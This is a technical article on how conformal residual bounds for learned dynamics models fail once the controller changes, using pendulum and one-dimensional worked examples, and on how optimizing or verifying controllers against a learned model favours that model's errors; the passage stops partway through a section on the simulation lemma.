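# Closed-loop distribution shift and controller exploitation of learned-model error

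## What a residual bound says and which data it speaks for

Closed-loop distribution shift is the change in the states and inputs a control system passes through when engineers replace its controller. It matters when they design the new controller with a learned model, a function fitted to recorded data that predicts how the system's state changes under a given input. Such a model always has some error, so engineers commonly measure the error on recorded data and then build a controller that tolerates an error of that size. But the new controller may take the system to states and inputs that the recordings do not cover, where the error can be larger. A related failure is model exploitation, in which an optimizer searching for the controller with the best predicted score selects one whose score depends on the model's errors, and that controller then performs worse on the real system than predicted.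 Control theory, statistics and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program improves a controller through experience) have each addressed parts of the problem. Whether a measured error bound still holds under the new controller depends first on what the measurement covers.

### The plant, the model and the residual

Control engineers call the real system the plant. A standard small example is the inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor must hold upright. Its state x consists of the angle θ from the vertical and the angular velocity θ̇, and its input u is the motor's torque. Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*, simulate a rod of 1 kg and 1 m with slight friction. With their constants filled in, the angular acceleration is about

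θ̈ = 14.7 sin θ − 0.03 θ̇ − 3u.

The engineer does not know this equation. In general notation the plant obeys ẋ = f(x,u) with f unknown, and the learned model f̂ stands in for it. Hsu and Tsukamoto use a polynomial of up to fifth degree in θ and θ̇, in which each term appears once alone and once multiplied by the torque. The true dynamics then split into a known and an unknown part:

f(x,u) = f̂(x,u) + ε(x,u).

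The unknown part ε is the residual, the difference between plant and model at one particular state and input.

Suppose a cruder model replaces sin θ with θ − θ³/6, puts the effect of the torque at 2.85 instead of 3, and is otherwise exact. The residual in the acceleration is then 14.7(sin θ − θ + θ³/6) − 0.15u. The first term is about 0.004 at half a radian, 0.12 at one radian and 3.6 at two. The second term has magnitude 0.3 at a torque of 2 and 1.05 at a torque of 7. The model's error therefore varies with the state and input, and is nearly a thousand times as large at some as at others.

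A controller, or policy, is a rule π that maps the observed state to an input, u = π(x). The input changes the state, and the new state determines the next input, forming a closed loop. If the plant is deterministic, the initial state and the controller together fix the trajectory of states and inputs. Random initial states therefore give a probability distribution over trajectories, called the controller's trajectory distribution. A second controller started from the same initial states has a different trajectory distribution. The function ε is the same under both controllers, but the two closed loops evaluate it on different distributions of states and inputs.

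### Two kinds of bound

A residual bound is a number r that the residual is claimed not to exceed. The older kind holds at every point of a region, meaning ‖ε(x,u)‖ ≤ r for all states x in a set 𝒳 and all inputs u in a set 𝒰. For the crude pendulum model, with angles up to one radian and torques up to 7, the smallest such r is about 1.17. The bound doesn't depend on the controller, so any controller that stays in the region may rely on it. Classical robust designs require such a bound, as Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, but in practice it is usually unknown. Finitely many measurements cannot establish it alone, because they don't limit the residual between the measured points. An engineer has to add an assumption, such as a limit on how fast the residual can vary, and can then claim the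 bound at best on a trusted domain close to the data.

The newer kind is a statement about probability. It fixes a controller π, a time horizon T and a distribution of initial states, and claims that

P( ‖ε(x(t),u(t))‖ ≤ r for all t from 0 to T ) ≥ 1 − α,

where the trajectory comes from π and α is a small failure probability. The probability on the left is the coverage. If a controller keeps the crude model's pendulum within half a radian and never uses a torque above 2, then r = 0.304 is enough, about a quarter of the regional figure. A smaller bound permits a less cautious controller, and one can estimate it from trajectories without any assumption about the shape of ε. In exchange, the claim covers only the controller that generated the trajectories.

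A proof that the closed loop is safe or stable uses the residual only at the states and inputs along each trajectory, so a bound along the trajectory is sufficient. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues state this explicitly and note that robust control usually assumes the bound over the whole region. The bound must hold on the trajectories produced by the deployed policy, the controller that will run on the plant and for which the engineer claims the guarantee. Data from the calibration policy, the controller that was running during the recording, give a bound of the right form but possibly for a different set of trajectories.

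### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is the usual statistical method for obtaining the probabilistic bound. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, credit Vovk and collaborators with developing its theory and applications over decades. Control engineers mostly use the split version, a short procedure, because it takes the learned model as fixed and needs no retraining.

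1. Divide the data. One part serves to fit f̂ and the other, the calibration set, consists of n trajectories that played no role in the fit. A model looks better on data it was fitted to than on new data, so residuals from the first part would be misleadingly small.
2. Give each calibration trajectory one score, the largest residual anywhere along it: s = max ‖ε(x(t),u(t))‖ over the horizon.
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and append +∞ at the end.
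4. Take as the bound r the score in position k = ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so r is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. With only 8 trajectories, k would be 9, so r would be the appended +∞ and the bound would be useless. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the general requirement for a finite bound as n ≥ (1−α)/α, which means at least 9 trajectories for 90% coverage and at least 99 for 99%.

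Residuals at neighbouring moments of one trajectory depend on each other, so a thousand time steps from one run are not a thousand independent measurements. Taking the maximum in the second step avoids this problem by giving the whole run one score. It also makes the bound hold at all times in the horizon at once, which the closed-loop proof uses. In practice the engineer sees the trajectory only at sampling times and may miss a peak between them. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues correct for this by adding LΔt to the largest sampled residual, where Δt is the sampling interval and L limits how fast the residual can change along the trajectory. This correction reintroduces, in a mild form, an assumption about the unknown function. The score also requires the plant's true rate of change, and Hsu and Tsukamoto assume noise-free measurements of it.

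If nothing distinguishes a new trajectory's score from the 99 calibration scores, the new score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks when all are sorted together. It is therefore among the lowest 90 with probability at least 0.9. A score among the lowest 90 of all 100 cannot exceed r, the 90th smallest calibration score, so the new trajectory's largest residual is at most r with probability at least 0.9. This holds however good the model is and however the residuals are distributed, though a poor model yields a large r.

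"Nothing distinguishes the new score" is the assumption of exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration and test scores leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The proof uses this assumption once, to claim that all ranks are equally likely, and the remaining steps depend on that claim. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. In a control system, the scores meet this condition if each calibration and test run draws its initial state independently from the same distribution and uses the same controller on the same plant.

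The 90% is an average over draws of the calibration set as well as over new trajectories, but an engineer normally has one calibration set and keeps it. Lindemann and colleagues explain that the actual coverage varies randomly from one calibration set to another, following a beta distribution when the scores are continuous. With 99 trajectories and α = 0.1, its mean is 0.90 and its standard deviation is about 0.03, so coverage with an unlucky set can be only 85%. To be confident about the set at hand, the engineer takes a higher-ranked score as the bound. In the version that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use, with 200 trajectories and 90% confidence in the calibration set, the bound is the 196th smallest score instead of the 181st, which the basic rule would use. With 115 trajectories or fewer, that version gives no finite bound. The higher-ranked score protects against bad luck in sampling,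 but like the basic rule, it assumes the same controller throughout.

### From the bound to the controller

The bound becomes useful once the engineer builds it into the controller. For safety the standard device is a barrier function h, which is nonnegative exactly on the set of safe states. If the controller ensures that h never falls faster than at the rate γh, for some constant γ > 0, then h approaches zero at most exponentially and never crosses it. With an exact model the condition would be ∇h·f + γh ≥ 0, where ∇h is the gradient of h and ∇h·f is its rate of change along the motion. The engineer has only f̂ and therefore imposes a stricter condition:

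∇h·f̂ + γh ≥ ‖∇h‖ r.

Here r is the robustness margin, the amount of model error that the condition can tolerate. The true rate of change of h is ∇h·f̂ + ∇h·ε. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second term can reduce it by at most ‖∇h‖‖ε‖, which is no more than ‖∇h‖r as long as ‖ε‖ ≤ r. The plant itself then satisfies ∇h·f + γh ≥ 0, and integrating over time gives h(x(t)) ≥ e^(−γt) h(x(0)), so a trajectory that starts safe stays safe up to the horizon. The error bound has to hold only at the pairs (x(t),u(t)) on the trajectory, and conformal prediction makes that event probable.

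At each moment, the controller picks from the inputs that satisfy the condition the one closest to the input a nominal controller would choose. If f̂ is linear in the input, as both pendulum models above are, this optimization problem is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve fast enough for real-time control. A larger r leaves fewer admissible inputs, and a large enough r leaves none.

Hsu and Tsukamoto, who introduced the combination under the name conformal robustness, tested the barrier version on a simulated car with a target speed of 20 m/s following another car going 15 m/s. The safe set is the set of states where the gap is at least one second of travel. Calibration gave r = 0.102 for a horizon of 5 seconds and a failure probability of 0.05. Since ‖∇h‖ is √2 here, the margin raises the right-hand side of the condition from 0 to about 0.14. In 30 runs from different safe initial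 states, the controller with the margin kept a safe gap, while the same design without the margin let the gap become too small.

The counterpart for stability uses a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target state and positive elsewhere. It requires ∇V·f̂ + cV ≤ −‖∇V‖r, so that V shrinks on the plant at rate c or faster. For the pendulum, Hsu and Tsukamoto obtained r = 0.196 with a horizon of 5 seconds and a failure probability of 0.1. With this r, the pendulum settled as the theory predicts in 30 simulated runs, while a controller that treated the model as exact did not achieve the predicted decay.

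For any r above zero, the stability condition fails at states near upright where the torque has no immediate effect on V, because ∇V·f̂ and cV shrink with the square of the distance from upright while ‖∇V‖r shrinks only in proportion to it. Hsu and Tsukamoto's result that the quadratic program yields a well-behaved controller assumes that there are no such states. Physically, an unknown constant push can hold the pendulum slightly off vertical, so a bound on the size of the error cannot by itself guarantee convergence to exactly zero. A weaker theorem that Hsu and Tsukamoto give for conditions that hold only approximately guarantees that the state stays small.

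### The circular dependence

The guarantee holds when the controller that generates the calibration data is also the one deployed. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues state the result for a fixed continuous policy π, with r computed from calibration trajectories collected under π. If π satisfies the barrier condition with that r, and the initial states are safe, then a new trajectory under π stays safe with probability at least 1−α. But fixing π in advance leaves the engineer nothing to design, and the purpose of the margin was to construct a controller. The quadratic program constructs its controller from r, so that controller did not exist when the calibration data were recorded.

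Hsu and Tsukamoto deal with this by assuming that the scores are exchangeable even if the inputs differ from sample to sample. The assumption includes the score of the new trajectory under the controller that uses r. Their theorems follow if it holds, but nothing in the construction guarantees it, and the crude pendulum model shows how it can fail. If the calibration policy stays within half a radian and a torque of 2, then r = 0.304. At a state where the condition without a margin already requires a torque of at least 2, and where the torque acts on only a tenth of the gradient of V, the controller must add 0.304/(2.85 × 0.1), or about 1.07, to make up for the margin. The total is then at least 3.07. The torque added to absorb model error has therefore raised the torque part of the residual to at least 0.15 × 3.07 = 0.46, about 1.5 times the bound.

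Recomputing r from the new trajectories gives a larger margin, which leads to yet another controller. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues construct a case in which a correctly calibrated margin turns a system that was always safe into one that is never safe. The dependence is circular because the margin determines the controller, the controller determines the trajectories, and the trajectories determine the residuals from which the engineer estimated the margin.

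## Check which controller produced the calibration data

The first check on a residual bound is to compare the calibration policy with the deployed policy. The policy includes everything that affects the input, such as the gains, the margin r, the torque limits, the state estimator and the fallback used when the quadratic program has no solution. Two versions of the software that differ only in r are therefore two policies. However, differences between policies matter only at the states that the runs reach, because two controllers that choose the same input at every state along a run produce the same run.

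Engineers often record data under a nominal controller and then add a safety filter, the quadratic program described above, which changes the nominal input only where the barrier condition with margin r requires it. They can quickly test whether the old data still support a coverage claim by computing from the recorded states where the filter would have acted. Let β be the fraction of nominal runs in which it would have acted. On a deterministic plant, a run in which the filter never acts is the same with and without it. A deployed run can therefore exceed r only if the nominal run from the same initial state exceeds r or the filter acts somewhere along it, so the coverage is at least 1 − α − β, or 88% with α = 0.1 and β = 0.02. Engineers should estimate β from recordings that they didn't use to set r. If the filter acts in most runs, this bound is useless, and the old data alone no longer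 support a claim about the new controller.

### A margin that makes every run unsafe

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give an example of this failure that one can solve by hand. The state is a single number x, the safe states are those with x ≥ 0, and the barrier function is h(x) = x. The learned model and the plant are

model: ẋ = u,  plant: ẋ = −(1+x)u.

At every safe state, a positive input lowers x, but the model predicts that it raises x. The residual is −(1+x)u − u = −(2+x)u, so its magnitude at a safe state is at least twice that of the input.

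The calibration policy applies the constant input u = −u₀ with u₀ = 0.3 for T = 2 seconds, starting from an x(0) that is uniform on [0,1]. The plant then follows ẋ = 0.3(1+x), which gives x(t) = (1+x(0))e^(0.3t) − 1. Since x only grows, every calibration run is safe. The size of the residual, 0.3(2+x(t)), grows with x and is largest at the end of the run, so the score is

s = u₀(2 + x(T)) = u₀(1 + (1+x(0))e^(u₀T)).

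Because x(0) is uniform, the scores are uniform too, between 0.85 and 1.39. For α = 0.1, the bound is the score of a run that starts at x(0) = 0.9:

r = u₀(1 + (2−α)e^(u₀T)) = 0.3 × (1 + 1.9 × 1.822) ≈ 1.34.

This is the exact 90% quantile, which the split conformal procedure approaches as the number of calibration runs grows. Sampling error therefore does not affect what follows.

Next comes the filter. The gradient of h is 1, so the barrier condition with the margin is u + γx ≥ r. With γ = 0.5 it requires u ≥ 1.34 − 0.5x. The nominal input is still −0.3, and the admissible input closest to it is

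π(x) = max{−0.3, 1.34 − 0.5x}.

For x between 0 and 1, the second term lies between 0.84 and 1.34, so the filter replaces a small negative input with a larger positive one. It would leave the nominal input unchanged only above x = 3.28, and no calibration run exceeded x = 2.64. The replay test described above would therefore have flagged every run, with β = 1.

When a deployed run starts, the size of its residual is (2+x(0))(1.34 − 0.5x(0)). This is at least 2.5 for every x(0) between 0 and 1, so every run immediately exceeds r = 1.34, and coverage is 0% instead of 90%. The deployed scores over whole runs lie between 2.68 and 2.73, and even the lowest is nearly twice the highest calibration score. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues argue more generally that the initial residual is at least 2(r − γ), which is larger than r whenever γ < r/2. That condition holds here because γ = 0.5 and r/2 = 0.67.

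The runs also leave the safe set. The plant now follows ẋ = −(1+x)(1.34 − 0.5x), so x falls at a rate of at least r − γ = 0.84 per second while it is between 0 and 1. A run that starts at x = 1 crosses zero within 1/0.84 = 1.19 seconds, well within the 2 seconds. Solving the equation exactly puts the crossing at 0.63 seconds, and every other run crosses sooner because it starts lower.

Enlarging the margin, the usual response to a failed guarantee, makes things worse in this case. At the boundary x = 0 the filter sets u = r. The model predicts that x will rise at rate r, but on the plant x falls at rate r, so a larger margin pushes the system out of the safe set faster. With r = 0 the controller would be max{−0.3, −0.5x}, which is never positive at a safe state, and every run would stay safe. With a small positive r, runs that start above 2r move away from the boundary and runs that start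 below 2r move towards it. If r exceeds 0.5, every run that starts in [0,1] moves towards the boundary. If the engineer records the deployed runs and recalibrates, the new margin is 2.73, the scores of the next runs lie between 5.5 and 6.7, and the slowest run leaves the safe set after 0.28 seconds.

Increasing the margin cannot make it cover the residual, because each extra unit of margin adds one unit to the input and therefore at least two units to the residual. This feedback is weaker in the crude pendulum model. At the state considered earlier, where the torque acts on a tenth of the gradient of V, each extra unit of margin adds about 0.53 units to the residual, so a margin of about 0.64 would cover the error it causes there.

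A model with the wrong sign is an extreme case, and an engineer would probably notice it. During calibration the model predicts that x falls at 0.3 per second while it rises at 0.3 or more, and a plot of predicted against measured rates would show this. The conformal score does not reveal it because the score keeps only the size of the error. Coverage can also fail with a much better model. In the pendulum the modelled torque effect is off by only 5%, yet where the torque acts on less than about a twentieth of the gradient, each unit of margin adds more than one unit of residual. The residual bound is no longer valid there, although the pendulum may still be stable because the extra torque helps far more than its error hurts. In the hand-solved example, the failure of coverage leads to a failure of safety because the model has the wrong sign.

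### How feedback breaks exchangeability

Exchangeability can fail in a control loop for several reasons, and they call for different remedies.

A new controller takes the plant through other states and applies other inputs, but the residual function stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift, where the inputs to a prediction come from a new distribution but the relation between inputs and outcomes stays fixed. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) describes the problem this way for model predictive control, in which the controller repeatedly optimizes a short plan and carries out its beginning. It treats the distribution of the prediction error at a given state as fixed and the distribution of states as dependent on the policy. Its remedy works region by region and has to allow for the shift that remains within each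 region, because a controller can spend its time where the region's errors are largest.

For the residual of a dynamics model, the fixed relation holds only if we count the control input along with the state. At 0.3 radians, the crude pendulum model is wrong by 0.15 under a torque of 1 and by 0.45 under a torque of 3. So a plot showing that two controllers visit the same angles and velocities doesn't show that they meet the same errors. In the hand-solved example, both policies begin between 0 and 1, so their states overlap at the start, but their inputs never do. Giving each run a single score doesn't help with this shift, because the score of a deployed run is still the maximum over a kind of trajectory that the calibration set doesn't contain.

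An engineer who uses the calibration scores to pick the controller can lose coverage even if the states and inputs don't change. Suppose ten controllers have the same distribution of scores, and the engineer calibrates each on its own nine trajectories with α = 0.1. Each bound is then the largest of nine scores, and a new run stays below it with probability 90%. If the engineer deploys the controller with the smallest bound, its average coverage drops to 73%, because the smallest of the ten bounds is likely to come from runs with unusually low scores. With 99 trajectories per controller, coverage drops by about five percentage points.

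Fannjiang and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design*, introduced the term feedback covariate shift for cases where someone uses earlier data to choose the new inputs. The new inputs have a different distribution, as in ordinary covariate shift, but they also depend statistically on the earlier data. Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, count policy optimization as an instance and reweight the calibration data to adjust for it. A safety filter with a calibrated margin is another instance, because the scores determine r and r determines the input. The hand-solved example leaves this effect out by using the exact quantile instead of a sample estimate, so it shows that the change in inputs alone can destroy the guarantee. Using whole-run scores doesn't remove the dependence on the calibration data, but using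 scores from new runs recorded after the engineer has stopped changing the controller does.

**Dependence between the steps of one run.** Residuals within one run are not exchangeable. In the calibration run that starts at x(0) = 0.5, the residual rises from 0.75 at the start to 0.91 after one second and 1.12 after two. If an engineer calibrated on the first second and tested on the next, every test residual would be larger than every calibration residual, even though the controller had not changed.

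Some conformal methods for time series don't require exchangeability, but control complicates their use because the controller's decisions produce the later data. Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* that one such method had been applied only where earlier predictions and decisions don't affect later data.

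The whole-trajectory score fixes the dependence here, provided the runs are independent. If each run starts where the last one stopped, or if the controller keeps learning from one run to the next, the scores are dependent again.

The same method works for groups of robots. In *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, Cherenson and Panagou (2026) give each mission one score for each class of robot. If at least four of five robots must keep their tracking error within the bound, the mission's score is the fourth smallest of the five errors. The robots may influence each other in any way during a mission, because only whole missions need to be exchangeable. But a new margin changes what the robots do on the next mission, so Cherenson and Panagou conclude that such margins "cannot generally be calibrated offline".

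In the cases so far, the plant responds to a given state and input as it always did, but people and other agents can also react to the controller. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a car and a pedestrian. A predictor forecasts the pedestrian's path, and calibration gives a radius around the forecast that contains the real path with probability 1 − α. The car plans a route that avoids that region. Suppose pedestrians stray less than expected under a cautious plan, so the engineer shrinks the radius. The car then drives closer or faster, and pedestrians may stop, hurry or turn back, which they had no reason to do before. Recordings of people crossing in front of a slow car do not show how they behave when it accelerates.

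Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues write the pedestrian's next state as f_Y(y, x, u, ν), where y is the pedestrian's present state, x and u are the car's state and input, and ν stands for the pedestrian's intentions. The function f_Y is fixed, so if the car and pedestrian were recorded together and the forecast used both, the problem would again be covariate shift. The forecast in the example leaves out the car, so the relation between its inputs and the outcomes has changed, and a method that assumes this relation is fixed doesn't apply. Using one score per encounter handles the dependence between moments of the encounter but doesn't solve this problem.

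### What Hsu and Tsukamoto assume

The hand-solved example is a criticism of Hsu and Tsukamoto's conformal robustness method. It violates their assumption that the scores are exchangeable, so it does not reveal a mathematical error in their theorems. The violation is easy to overlook because the next sentence in their paper is "We do not assume u(·) to be the same across all samples." The only condition on the input is that the resulting dynamics be locally Lipschitz, which means that they do not change arbitrarily fast with the state.

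The two statements can both hold, for example when every run, including the new one, draws its controller at random from the same pool. The inputs then differ from run to run, but the scores remain exchangeable. However, the controller with margin r is not in that pool, because it did not exist when the calibration data were collected.

Hsu and Tsukamoto also simulated two systems in which neural networks represent the barrier or Lyapunov function. In one, a car moving at a constant 1 m/s steers around an obstacle with a radius of 2 m, and calibration gave r = 0.554 for a horizon of 10 seconds and a failure probability of 0.1. The car with the margin reached its target, while the same design without the margin hit the obstacle. In the other, a cart balances a pole, and calibration gave r = 0.144 for 5 seconds and a failure probability of 0.05. In tests from 100 initial states, only the controller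 with the margin achieved the predicted decay. Both systems use r to train the networks, so the calibration data affect the certificate as well as the control input.

These comparisons are good evidence that a margin helps, but weaker evidence that the stated probability is right. Even if 30 independent runs all succeed, the failure probability may still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence, above the 5% claimed for the car-following system. Hsu and Tsukamoto also don't report which controller produced the calibration runs, or how often the residual exceeded r once the new controller was running, which can't be inferred from the runs being safe. When Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues kept the margin from a single calibration in their own simulations, it worked well on a version of the same pendulum. In a maze of 17 obstacles, however, only 66.8% of runs stayed within a bound meant to cover 90%,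 although no run became unsafe.

One part of the paper by Hsu and Tsukamoto does collect data in the right order. Neural networks often satisfy the barrier or Lyapunov condition only approximately, so the paper adds a second calibration to bound the violations. The engineer fixes r, builds the controller that uses it, and then records new trajectories under that controller. However, the theorem reuses the old r and again assumes exchangeability for it. The engineer could instead use the new trajectories to check whether the residual still stays below r, since the first calibration already assumes the engineer can measure the plant's true rate of change. This check would at least reveal a failure like the one in the hand-solved example. To repair such a failure as well, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues adjust the margin for the change of controller each time they recalibrate.

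As a relaxation, Hsu and Tsukamoto propose weighted conformal prediction, using a theorem by Barber and colleagues. The engineer gives calibration run i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, larger if the run resembles the new one, and divides it by 1 plus the sum of all the weights to get w̃ᵢ. The appended score of +∞ gets the remaining share. The bound is the weighted quantile of the scores, and the guarantee becomes

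coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ · d(Z, Zⁱ).

Here Z is the list of all scores including the new one, and Zⁱ is Z with the new score and the i-th score swapped. The total variation distance, d, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the scores are exchangeable, each swap doesn't change the distribution of the list, so the last term is zero.

For the hand-solved example, this guarantee is empty whatever the weights. Calibration and deployed scores never overlap, so every distance is 1 and the loss of coverage is the sum of the w̃ᵢ. A finite bound requires this sum to be at least 1 − α, which makes the guaranteed coverage zero or less. With smaller weights the bound becomes infinite, which is correct because the calibration runs contain no information about positive inputs. In less extreme cases, d depends on the scores of a controller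 that has not run yet, so the engineer must assume a limit on it. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026) states such a limit explicitly. It allows the calibration scores and the new score to have different distributions, and it assumes that the error distribution changes only gradually from one state and input to the next. The loss of coverage then grows with the distance between the new point and the calibration points. The assumption may be wrong for a given plant, but readers can judge whether it is plausible.

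The original assumption is sometimes reasonable, or wrong in a harmless direction. If the residual is nearly constant over the relevant states and inputs, as with a small unmodelled load that exerts the same force everywhere, the scores hardly depend on the controller. If the safety filter almost never acts, the deployed runs are almost all nominal runs. Coverage also holds if the calibration runs were harder for the model to predict than the deployed ones, for example because the engineer applied large and varied inputs. The scores are not exchangeable in that case, but the deployed scores tend to be smaller, so the bound is conservative. Each of these arguments requires some knowledge of how the residual behaves under the inputs that the new controller will apply. If the calibration policy never applied such inputs, that knowledge has to come from physics or another experiment.

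### Questions to ask of a published guarantee

1. Which controller produced the calibration runs, and is the guarantee about that controller or about a different one?
2. Did the calibration scores influence the deployed controller, through its margin, its gains, the training of a network or the choice among several candidates?
3. What counts as one sample: a time step, a whole run or a whole mission? Did each sample start from an independent draw of the initial state?
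4. Do the calibration and deployed runs overlap in their inputs as well as in their states?
5. Can anyone or anything in the environment react to the controller, and did the calibration runs include reactions to this one?
6. If the controllers differ, which assumption connects them, and how large a change does it allow?
7. Did the tests measure the residual under the deployed controller, or only count how many runs were safe?

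## Estimate how strongly optimization selects model errors

Changing the controller can raise or lower the residual. If an engineer changed it at random, the learned model would predict too high a score for some new controllers and too low a score for others, and these errors might cancel on average. An optimizer keeps the controller with the highest predicted score. A controller can score highest because it is good or because the model overestimates its score, so the model tends to overestimate the score of the controller that the optimizer keeps.

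### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for analysts who rank projects by estimated value. To apply it to controllers, let J(π) be the score of controller π on the plant and Ĵ(π) its score under the learned model, where higher is better. Suppose the predictions are unbiased, so that the error Ĵ(π) − J(π) averages zero for any controller chosen in advance. The controller with the highest prediction will still, on average, score lower on the plant than the model predicts.

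Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let π̂ have the highest predicted score and π* the highest true score. Then Ĵ(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π*) and J(π̂) ≤ J(π*), so

Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π*) − J(π*).

The right side averages zero, because π* does not depend on the errors. The winner's overstatement on the left therefore averages zero or more.

The average amount by which the best-looking candidate's performance is overstated grows with the number of candidates. If all are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, Smith and Winkler put this overstatement at 0.85 standard deviations for three candidates and 1.54 for ten. For the same case, DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, compute 3.04 for 500 candidates and 3.85 for 10,000. By their approximation, the best-looking of 1,000 equally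 good controllers appears, on average, about 3.2 standard deviations better than it is.

The growth from 500 to 10,000 is slow because very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution. They are more common when a model is accurate near its data and badly wrong elsewhere. If errors follow a standard Cauchy distribution, half are smaller than 1 in size, but the formula of DasGupta and colleagues gives a median of about 459 for the largest of 1,000 errors.

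If the candidates are equally good, selecting among them makes the forecast inaccurate but doesn't lead to a worse choice. When they differ, the best one is still often chosen. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) consider three alternatives whose true values are one standard deviation of the error apart. The best is chosen 73% of the time, and the overstatement averages 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 they first printed. When the true values are three standard deviations apart, the best is chosen 98% of the time and the overstatement averages 0.07 standard deviations.

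Suppose a large pool of candidates has true scores with standard deviation τ and model errors with standard deviation σ, both normal and independent. On average, error then accounts for a share σ²/(σ² + τ²) of the winner's apparent advantage over the average candidate. This share is a fifth if σ is half of τ, and half if they are equal. An engineer can estimate both numbers by running a few randomly chosen candidates on the plant. The share grows during a search, because once the optimizer has discarded the poor controllers, the rest have similar true scores. τ is then small, and further selection mostly selects for errors.

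Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that starts from a prior distribution of true values and pulls each estimate towards it, which removes the overstatement on average. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply those distributions. When a controller goes beyond the data, the engineer doesn't know the distribution of the model's error.

Controllers scored with the same learned model also share errors, and Smith and Winkler note that positive correlation weakens the optimizer's curse. An error that raises every score by the same amount doesn't affect which controller is chosen. A thousand controllers with slightly different gains therefore count as far fewer than a thousand independent candidates.

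Searching over more parameters makes an optimizer select model errors more strongly. Suppose a controller has d gains, and the error in its score changes with each gain at an independent random rate of typical size s. A step of length one changes the error by about s in a random direction, but raises it by about s√d in the direction in which the error rises fastest. Near the plant's best controller, the true score J is almost flat, so the slope of the model's score Ĵ comes mostly from the error, and an optimizer that follows this slope moves in the direction that raises the error fastest. With 100 gains, its step changes the error about ten times as much as a random step of the same length.

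The crude pendulum model shows the effect without any randomness. Suppose the task is to hold the rod still at any angle between one and two radians, using as little torque as possible. The model predicts a required torque of 4.30 at one radian and 3.44 at two, so the optimizer chooses two radians. On the plant, the required torques are 4.12 and 4.46, so one radian is the better choice. For an angle picked at random from this range, the model understates the torque by 0.17 on average. At the optimizer's choice, it understates the torque by 1.02, about six times as much. With a torque of only 3.44 at two radians, the rod accelerates away from upright at about 3 rad/s².

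### Verification against the model also selects

A formal proof that a controller satisfies the barrier condition may not protect against this, because the proof can be correct about the model f̂ even if the condition fails on the plant. Suppose a verification tool checks each candidate using f̂ in place of the plant, and the engineer keeps only the candidates that pass. Let m(π) be the smallest value of ∇h·f + γh that controller π reaches on the plant. The tool computes the corresponding value for the model, which is m(π) plus an error, and passes the controller if that value is nonnegative.

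In an example with 1,000 candidates, the errors are normal with standard deviation 1. Ten candidates satisfy the condition on the plant with m = 2, and the other 990 violate it with m = −2. The tool accepts a violating candidate only when the error exceeds 2, which has probability 2.3%. About 10 good candidates and 23 violating ones then pass, so 70% of the verified controllers violate the condition on the plant. The errors average about zero over all 1,000 candidates but 2.4 over the violating ones that passed. A synthesis program that proposes controllers until one passes applies the same filter.

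Requiring a margin raises the threshold, but whether this is enough depends on the kind of residual bound. A bound that holds throughout the region stays valid however candidates are selected. With probabilistic bounds, selection can favour candidates whose calibration runs went well by chance, as in the earlier example of ten controllers.

One safe correction is to divide the allowed failure probability by the number of candidates. To keep the total at 1% for 1,000 candidates, each candidate needs a failure probability α of 0.001%. Split conformal prediction requires n ≥ (1−α)/α calibration trajectories, so each candidate would need at least 99,999, which is rarely practical.

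*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned models used in planning and control, argues that an evaluation inside a model is evidence only to the extent that the evaluator is independent of the system it evaluates and the simulated conditions cover the operating domain. A verifier that uses the optimizer's own f̂ is not independent. It can catch mistakes in the optimization, but it wrongly confirms that a torque of 3.44 holds the pendulum at two radians, because f̂ has the same error in both uses. A second model fitted to the same recordings is only partly independent, since neither model has data on the states that the recordings missed.

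### How one-step errors add up

The size of the error in Ĵ is rarely known in advance, but an engineer may be able to bound the model's error over a single step. The simulation lemma converts this one-step bound into a bound on the error in Ĵ. Kearns and Singh introduced the lemma in 2002 for Markov decision processes, in which the controller picks an action at each step and the plant moves to a random next state whose distribution depends only on the current state and action.

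Let each step earn a reward between 0 and 1, and let the score be the expected sum of rewards, with each step of delay reducing a reward's weight by the factor 1 − 1/N. The weights add up to N, which is called the effective horizon. Let δ be the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the plant's distribution of the next state and the model's. If the model has the correct rewards, the original lemma states that for every policy

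|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ δN(N − 1).

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, improve this to

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ N − N/(1 + (N − 1)δ).

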